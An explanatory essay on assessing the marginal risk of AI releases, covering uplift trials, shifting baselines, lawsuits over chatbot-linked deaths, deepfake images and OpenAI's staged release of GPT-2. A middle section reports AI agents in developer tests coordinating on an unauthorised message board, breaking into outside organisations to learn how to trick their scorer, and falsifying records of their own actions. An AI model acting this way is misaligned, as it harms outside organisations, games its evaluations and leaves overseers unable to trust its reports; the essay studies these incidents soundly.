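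The Mythos Preview system card reports a more recent trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI earned about 64 per cent of the available marks for written plans, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, although even the best plans were not fully workable. This is evidence that 2026 models help experts write better plans. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, or any laboratory trial of experts.

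### Reading a trial that finds no effect

The trial by Hong and colleagues had little chance of detecting even a large effect, so its figures of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent don't show that AI fails to help novices in the laboratory. Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting an effect its power. If AI doubles people's success rate and a trial has 90 per cent power to detect a doubling, nine out of ten such trials would find a significant difference.

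Hong and colleagues planned their trial to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect they expected. They predicted that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core sequence, so about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks were much harder than they expected, and only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent.

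A trial's statistical power also depends on how hard the task is. If everyone fails or everyone succeeds, the trial cannot show whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues got more information from recording how far each person progressed than from counting the few who finished.

The choice of participants matters just as much, because the same model may help novices and experts by different amounts. Trials with novices alone could miss most of the added danger. A large relative increase in success rate can also mean only a small increase in danger. For example, 1,000 novices and 100 experts might attempt a difficult harmful task. If AI quadruples the novices' success rate from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, three more succeed. If AI raises the experts' rate from 30 to 39 per cent, nine more succeed, even though their rate is only 1.3 times as high.

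Volunteers also differ from attackers. OpenAI's participants worked alone in sessions of at most five hours, whereas an attacker might have a team and several months. But Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Finally, a trial tests only the models that its participants used. Most of the models in the laboratory trial predated Mythos Preview by about a year, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do. Newer models are usually more capable, so if an old model gives people substantial help, a newer one probably does too. A developer can therefore use old evidence of uplift as a reason for caution, but it needs a new trial before it can claim that a stronger model provides no uplift, because a newer model might help even if an old one didn't.

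To calculate marginal risk from uplift, the developer also needs to know how likely the harm was before the release, which none of these trials measured. A release that makes a $1 billion disaster 1.4 times as likely adds $400 of expected harm a year if the disaster's yearly probability was one in a million, and $4 million if it was 1 per cent.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The "without" case in the formula could be a world with no modern AI, the developer's own previous model, or the most dangerous model that anyone can already use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* says that developers often do not specify which they mean. It warns that if each company compares its model with the latest ones, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

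Suppose the yearly chance of the $1 billion cyberattack starts at 2 per cent, and each new model raises it by a fifth of its current level. Every developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than what people already have. But after ten releases the chance is 12.4 per cent, and the expected harm has grown from $20 million to $124 million a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and considers it especially dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases once the total risk is too high.

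A developer could also exploit the rule on purpose. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level of risk through several smaller releases. The post compares AI companies to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. If one laboratory has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, an equally careless laboratory elsewhere does not excuse it.

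A commenter on the post imagines three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI to appear has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is about 89 per cent with three developers and about 86 per cent with two. Each developer could therefore defend itself as Parfit's torturers could have, by claiming to add very little (here, less than 3 percentage points), even though the three together create the entire risk.

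*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

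The argument for such a rule is reasonable. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, strict safeguards on a second one may cost a lot and protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if attackers know about the first model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are no more useful together than apart. The developer also has to judge its competitor's model and safeguards, which it usually cannot examine.

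The argument is weaker still when the people at risk are the model's own users. A terrorist needs only one model, but a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice or encourages suicide can harm people who never used the first. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of users. The second chatbot would add no harm only if its users would otherwise have used the first and been treated just as badly.

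The same problem affects rules about how carefully to test a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. This focuses testing on the releases that would change the most. But as closed models improve, an open model whose abilities haven't changed gets lighter checks, although it can still do just as much damage.

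The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model should compare it with those already available, because it needs to know what the release would change. A government deciding whether the whole industry has become too dangerous needs a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023. If developers published both figures, readers could see how much danger a new model adds and how much has built up over successive releases.

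### Disasters too rare to observe

Nobody can directly measure the 2 and 3 per cent in the example. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two apart by the usual standard of significance, researchers would need to observe nearly 4,000 years with the release and as many without it. For rarer disasters, they would need even longer.

Developers have to estimate such probabilities from smaller pieces of evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one approach. The assessor breaks the path to harm into steps, uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate each step as it would be without AI, and then estimates how much AI changes it. This shows which step an expert disagrees with, but the final figure still depends heavily on judgement.

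The result can be very uncertain because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If experts put the probability at 1 to 3 per cent without the release and 2 to 4 per cent with it, the release might add as much as $30 million of expected harm or reduce it by as much as $10 million. The result is more certain if the experts disagree mainly about the probability without the release. One expert may think the release raises the probability from 1 to 2 per cent and another from 3 to 4 per cent, but both would say that it adds $10 million of expected harm. Williams and colleagues similarly write that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk.

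Subtracting a baseline is especially difficult for models that act on their own, because there is no record of how often this happened before such models existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the ordinary sense. Setting the earlier probability at zero would make all the risk marginal, so subtracting it would change nothing.

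### Harms without a clear path

Marginal risk is easiest to estimate when someone can describe how the harm would happen. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate, for example, investigators can identify him and the tool he used, and ask whether he could have made the image with Photoshop. They can also count similar cases before and after the tool appeared.

The calculation requires only the probable number of victims, not their identities, so it can include statistical victims such as the hospital patients.

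The loss of trust in recordings is much harder to assess. Juries come to doubt genuine evidence because many people make fakes for different reasons, not because any one person sets out to cause that doubt, and honest news about fakes may contribute too. The assessor would therefore struggle even at the first step, identifying who would misuse the model and how. The fourth step lacks a comparison group, because even jurors who have never used AI live in a society where everyone knows that recordings can be faked. Researchers could show fakes to some volunteers and measure whether they became more suspicious of genuine recordings, but a short experiment would reveal little about what happens over ten years.

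The formula also assumes an event that either happens or does not. But trust can decline a little with each release, and the harm may depend on the total decline. If courts can cope with some fakes but stop working properly once half of all jurors distrust recordings, the release that takes distrust from 49 to 50 per cent looks responsible for all the harm, while the earlier ones seem harmless. It would make more sense to estimate the releases' combined effect and then discuss how to divide the responsibility.

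A developer that counts only the harms it can calculate in effect treats the rest as zero. It could instead list them as unknown and say what evidence would allow an estimate, such as regular surveys of whether jurors believe genuine recordings. These surveys would have to begin before the models spread, because nobody can later measure how much people used to trust what they saw.

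## Who has been harmed so far

By autumn 2026, families had sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives, and people had used image generators to undress strangers in photographs. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had also broken into outside organisations during tests by their developers. These harms are better documented than any loss of trust in recordings, because particular people or organisations suffered them and could complain, but it is often still hard to show that a model caused them.

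### Users who died

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters, and become deeply attached to one of them. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the company had not taken proper steps to prevent an inappropriate relationship between her son and a chatbot, and that the platform had responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

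Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it from the suit. According to Courthouse News, it cited earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. It also argued that its chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply. In May 2025 the judge let much of the case continue. She was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about its design, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not show that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

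No court is likely to decide that question now. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy. Anyone who sues it later may therefore struggle to collect compensation.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and blamed his "misuse" of the product. It said that Raine had described suicidal thoughts that began several years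 before he first used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

Neither the referrals nor Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts show whether ChatGPT harmed him. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still do harm in its other replies. Raine's history suggests that ChatGPT did not create his risk of suicide, but ChatGPT could have increased that risk. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI says the family quoted "selective portions" of the conversations, and the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot yet judge who is right. Even the full transcripts could not show what Raine would have done without ChatGPT.

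In early 2026, a California court grouped *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases under one judge. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More families have sued since, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

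Another suit from that month concerns a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. Her parents say that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while the rules on medical advice are weaker. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build the protection their daughter needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If they are right about the rules, OpenAI protected copyright holders, who are third parties, more firmly than it protected its own users. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since discontinued GPT-4o, the model involved.

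### What OpenAI's figures on suicidal users mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be roughly 1.2 million people.

The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If the chatbot made only 1 in 1,000 of them worse, it would have harmed 1,200 people in a single week.

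OpenAI warns that the estimate could change, because it is hard to detect something so rare without false alarms. Suppose the true share of users was 0.1 per cent. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged just 0.06 per cent of everyone else would also give 0.15 per cent.

OpenAI also reports that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automatic grader scored the updated model as 91 per cent compliant with the company's standards, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. This is evidence that the replies improved, which may well save lives, but OpenAI did not measure what happened to the users. Rating replies is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who did so agreed with one another only 71 to 77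 per cent of the time.

To learn whether its model affects suicidal planning, OpenAI would need to compare similar users who had different versions of the model. It could give an update to a random half of its users a month early and count how many people in each group later showed signs of suicidal planning. Keeping a safer model from people in distress just to run an experiment would be hard to justify, but companies often release updates gradually for technical reasons. Choosing at random who gets them first would provide a comparison without delaying the release.

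### People shown in fake sexual images

In January 2024, fake explicit pictures of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one post received more than 45 million views. Most victims are not famous. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that generate nude versions of people's photographs. People had visited the sites 200 million times in six months. In 2025, the child-safety organisation Thorn published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, in which about 1 in 17 said they had been the target of a deepfake nude.

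At the end of December 2025, many users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check what users had asked for or which photographs they had started with, so its estimate doesn't show how many images depicted real people who had not consented. In January, as governments opened investigations, X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

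Cause is much less disputed in these cases than in the lawsuits over suicides, because the image is itself the injury and investigators can often find out which tool made it. A company could still argue that the same person would have used another tool, but this is a weak defence for a product that offers such images free to millions of people who had never looked for a specialised website.

### People whom a user threatened or attacked

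Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern users' violence against other people. The widow of a man who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. OpenAI replied in October 2026 that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Another suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. His family's lawyers say that ChatGPT worsened his mental illness, so the same conversations may have harmed both him and his mother.

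In these cases, the harm also depended on another person's decision. In the Florida case, the court would have to consider what ChatGPT wrote, what the gunman already intended, and whether OpenAI should have noticed. OpenAI's best defence is that the gunman was responsible, but more than one party can be responsible for a death, and product safety often depends on anticipating what a dangerous customer might do.

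A third party who knows she is in danger can sometimes get protection in advance. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May. The order restricted one user's access to protect one known person, without affecting other customers. Courts cannot do the same for a statistical victim, since nobody knows whose account to lock.

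### Organisations attacked during developers' own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately, and mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. After the attack, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

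METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and many had recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. METR concluded that the agents aimed mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, and less to steal the answers.

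The investigator Ryan Greenblatt adds in a summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), that OpenAI used the main model in the attack only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Keeping the main model from customers therefore did not protect Hugging Face.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, the restricted Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Also in 2026, a developer's test agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

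METR's report is an unusually detailed account of such an incident, but it does not cover how much Hugging Face or its users lost, because the extent of the break-in was outside the agreed scope. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents often made mistakes. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

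METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that while writing it kept in mind that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate. It has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Air accident investigators do not need an airline's invitation, and an AI investigator with similar legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back.

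### Effects on elections, fraud and trust

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. Regulators identified the political consultant behind the calls and fined him $6 million. Biden was an identifiable third party, but any voters who stayed home because of the call are much harder to identify.

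Studies of the 2024 elections found less harm than many people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the British general election, and found no evidence that such material had changed the result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. In half of them, nobody intended to deceive. People could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

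These findings make it unlikely that fakes had a large effect on the elections, but they do not rule out smaller ones. Each election happens only once, so researchers cannot compare it with the same election without the fakes. A poll with a margin of error of 3 points could not detect a shift of half a per cent of voters, though a shift of that size is enough to decide a close election.

A single case of AI fraud can be clear, but the total harm is much less clear. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of his colleagues. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from AI, partly because the victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote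 it.

The best evidence of harm to trust comes from experiments. In 2020, the political scientists Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The fake misled relatively few viewers but left many uncertain, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. A closely related worry is that people will stop believing genuine recordings.

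Experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno are more reassuring. The researchers tested more than 15,000 Americans to see whether a politician could escape a real scandal by calling it fake. The tactic won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. However, the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were rare, so the result might be different now. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out. Surveys of public trust can't replace them, because trust in the American news media had been falling for decades before these AI tools appeared.

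### What the records leave out

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common a harm is. Before suing, a family has to discover that a chatbot was involved, recover the conversations and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Garcia found out about her son's relationship with a chatbot only after his death, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Someone shown in a fake nude may be too ashamed to report it or may not know it exists. Lawsuits may also increase just because a favourable ruling has encouraged lawyers to bring more.

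The developer often controls the evidence. Megan Garcia told a US Senate committee that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but that she could not, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). Settlements also keep evidence from the public, since the parties no longer have to present it at trial.

Lawsuits can overstate harm too, because they begin as one side's account and some of the allegations may be false. One man has sued OpenAI because he believes ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

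Court records also leave out the people whom a chatbot helped. Suppose ChatGPT leads 20 people to attempt suicide and persuades 30 others not to. A few of the 20 cases might reach a court, but none of the 30 would. Someone who saw only the lawsuits would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT caused more suicide attempts than it prevented. Still, helping the 30 would not excuse OpenAI for the harm to the 20 if it could have prevented that harm without making ChatGPT less helpful to the others.

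Records of harm are least useful for judging a precaution that may have worked. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a withheld model is dangerous. If it is, withholding it has a 90 per cent chance of preventing any serious harm for a year. If it isn't, there will be no harm. A year without harm is then almost no evidence about whether the developer was right, since it should lower the outsiders' estimate only to about 47 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

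A competitor's release of a similar model without strong safeguards could provide more evidence. If nothing went wrong, the original developer probably exaggerated the danger. A developer that gives selected customers access can also count how often they or intruders try to misuse the model, which shows whether anyone wants to do the harm the developer fears.

### Why developers withhold some models and repair others

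Developers have mostly dealt with harm to users after releasing a product. In September 2025, the month after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers and people in crisis, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Character.AI added safety features for teenagers after two lawsuits. By contrast, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to prevent cyberattacks that had not yet happened.

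| Case | People or organisations at risk | Had similar harm already happened? | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Users, especially minors | Yes, according to the lawsuits | New safety features, then a ban on open-ended chats for minors |
| ChatGPT and suicide | Users | Yes, according to the lawsuits | Changes to the product |
| Grok's image editing | People in photographs | Yes | Limits on the feature |
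| Claude Mythos Preview | Anyone who depends on vulnerable software | Yes, but without this model | Restricted access |
| Meta's Voicebox | People whose voices others could copy | Yes, with other tools | Withholding |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | People whose voices others could copy | Yes, with other tools | Restricted access |

Timing explains part of this difference. The first recorded harm to users nearly always comes after release, because a product usually has no users before then. That alone does not show that developers care less about users than about the public. But timing explains less with each new model, because the company already knows what happened to users of its earlier models. OpenAI has begun to act on such knowledge. In October 2025, it said that for future models it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and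 self-harm.

Character.AI's ban is a partial exception to the pattern because it restricted access to protect the excluded users themselves. In autumn 2025, more than a year and a half after Setzer's death, the company said it would stop people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, which critics considered too agreeable, from its consumer app in February 2026, though it was an old model that few customers still chose.

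Voice tools are a clearer exception, because their developers held them back to protect people who might be imitated. In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, which could copy a voice from a two-second recording, but did not publish the model because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024 and gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get consent from anyone whose voice they copied. OpenAI also proposed a list of prominent people whose voices such tools should not imitate. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had no plans to release VALL-E 2, a voice model, or VASA-1, which turns a single photograph into a video of the person talking.

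These companies had evidence of actual harm. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, the fake Biden calls were two months old, and criminals had been using cloned voices for years. The prominent people on a list like the one OpenAI proposed could be identified before any harm occurred. Almost everyone else whose voice was on the internet was also at risk, but no one could tell in advance which of them would be harmed. However, the consultant in New Hampshire had got the fake Biden voice from a tool that was already on sale, so releasing one more voice model may have added little risk.

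The break-in at Hugging Face is a different kind of exception because an unreleased model had already harmed someone. A developer in that position can cite an actual victim rather than a prediction, but withholding the model would not by itself prevent another attack.

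## The withholding of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it predicted that people would misuse a program that wrote fluent English. The model had not harmed anyone when the company made this decision, and OpenAI spent the next nine months trying to find out whether its prediction was right.

### What OpenAI said in February

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full one, citing the danger of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Few of the people OpenAI worried about would have been using GPT-2 themselves. Abusive posts usually have a target, but misleading news would mostly affect readers who could not be individually identified. Biased text could hurt members of whatever group it disparaged, even if the user meant no harm. OpenAI's list of malicious uses did not mention bias.

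The many test scores in the announcement measured skill with language, not danger. The evidence of danger was a set of samples OpenAI had chosen by hand, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI said that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that about half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics like Brexit. It also listed failures, such as fires burning under water. It had not tested whether readers believed the text or whether GPT-2 would save a propagandist any work, and it cited no case of misuse. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

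Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and describes how OpenAI reached the decision to withhold GPT-2. A senior employee told him about using GPT-2 in an airport to write fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, then posting the results for colleagues, who became more worried. Their alarm shows that the text was surprisingly good for its time, but not how many people it would deceive.

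OpenAI also had motives that did not depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was. Staff wanted to set an example of caution before more powerful models arrived. They had also noticed Google researchers describing the generation of realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar model, and they wanted to frame the debate before Google did.

### From 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months, not to publish the rest of GPT-2. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI changed its position in May and began to speak of a staged release. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, or weights. The larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

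| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Published a paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Published samples from all four sizes and offered the larger models to partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Reported early results and published a model contract for sharing with partners |
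| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Reported its findings and published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version was much less open to misuse than the full model, and that many others could already train a similar one. Between releases, its staff watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns to see whether anyone planned to use the versions already published.

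A propagandist who finds an early, weaker model useless may wait for the stronger one, so a few months without observed misuse after an early stage are only limited evidence that the next stage is safe. Substantial research on social effects also takes weeks, months or sometimes years, as Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later wrote.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Four outside research groups studied the larger versions. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news articles credible. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had generated the samples and selected some to show readers, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72 per cent measures GPT-2 together with a human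 editor. To measure what GPT-2 added, the researchers would also have needed articles the same editor had written without it.

In a later survey, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI said that the small gain over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full model. This was an argument from marginal risk, so it depended on which earlier version was used for comparison. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version. The scores don't measure whether reading the text changed anyone's mind or behaviour.

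The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use GPT-2. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and the model produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would win them recruits. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after GPT-2 was retrained on a particular subject.

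OpenAI's detector identified text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time. In August the company had estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be used in practice. If people wrote a million posts a day on a social network, a detector that was wrong about 5 per cent of them would falsely flag 50,000, compared with 100 at an error rate of 0.01 per cent. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgement and information about where a text came from. It expected detection to become harder as models grew, and acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade it.

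### Copies by outsiders

OpenAI could withhold only its own model. The methods were mostly public, and the training text came from the web. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built specifically to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team did not publish the largest version at first, but gave it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked their identities by searching their names on Google.

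In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. The project had taken him about 200 hours and roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained the risks to him but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI developers needed to get used to caution before they built something more dangerous. Leahy decided not to publish. His model turned out to be much weaker than the original.

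In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a copy of GPT-2 that performed about as well as the original. They too used free computing from Google, worth $500,000, although Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could make the copy for under $10,000. He thought Google donated the computing to show off its chips. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer.

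Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back their large models in deference to OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia withheld one to avoid bad publicity, according to a senior OpenAI employee. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. But he thinks OpenAI shortened the delay by giving researchers so little access. Zellers' team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted.

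When OpenAI published the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger models were already public and said it had continued the staged release to provide a complete test of the process. The senior employee told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision.

### What critics and defenders argued

Many researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had briefed journalists before most scientists could try the model, and The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI was also raising money at the time. One researcher joked that GPT-2 had become dangerous by improving the record on a test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 17.5 (lower is better). The improvement was small, but the test did not measure how well GPT-2 wrote a whole page, which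 was what worried OpenAI. As Shevlane points out, any developer that claims a new danger also claims a new achievement, so its rivals are likely to see the claim as a boast.

Critics also complained that secrecy kept scientists from finding defences. Zellers argued that Grover was good at detecting its own fake news, so researchers needed access to such models. Shevlane asked him whether the public would be safer if someone handed out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers said he would not give everyone a gun, but would let researchers study guns. That is a good argument for giving many more researchers restricted access, but not for letting anyone download the model.

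Critics also said that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others could copy it. An assistant professor at New York University thought one person with enough computing power could do so in a month or two. A comparable copy took six months to become public, but by then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. The critics were right that others would copy the model, but a delay of several months is still useful if people spend it preparing.

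Shevlane found that opponents of such restrictions usually argued not that AI was harmless but that researchers could not control it or that governments should deal with misuse. One senior researcher could not imagine a model that would do more harm than good, because he considered models a form of knowledge and thought knowledge was beneficial overall. The interviews with 42 people are good evidence of how researchers reasoned, but not of how common each view was. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted on fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a more cautious case for release, without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have published the model.

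Almost nobody consulted the public that the restriction was supposed to protect. Salesforce said it had sought advice from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and that these experts drew on values "from across society". But a Partnership employee told Shevlane that only staff, not member organisations, had taken part, and that the staff had not recommended release. They had given Salesforce a list of questions, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

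Some of OpenAI's defenders thought the danger was real. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Others argued that OpenAI was setting a useful precedent, which was the argument that persuaded Leahy. By this reasoning, if OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, the world had only waited nine months for a text generator with obvious faults, whereas developers who never practised withholding models might be unable to do so when a mistake could kill people.

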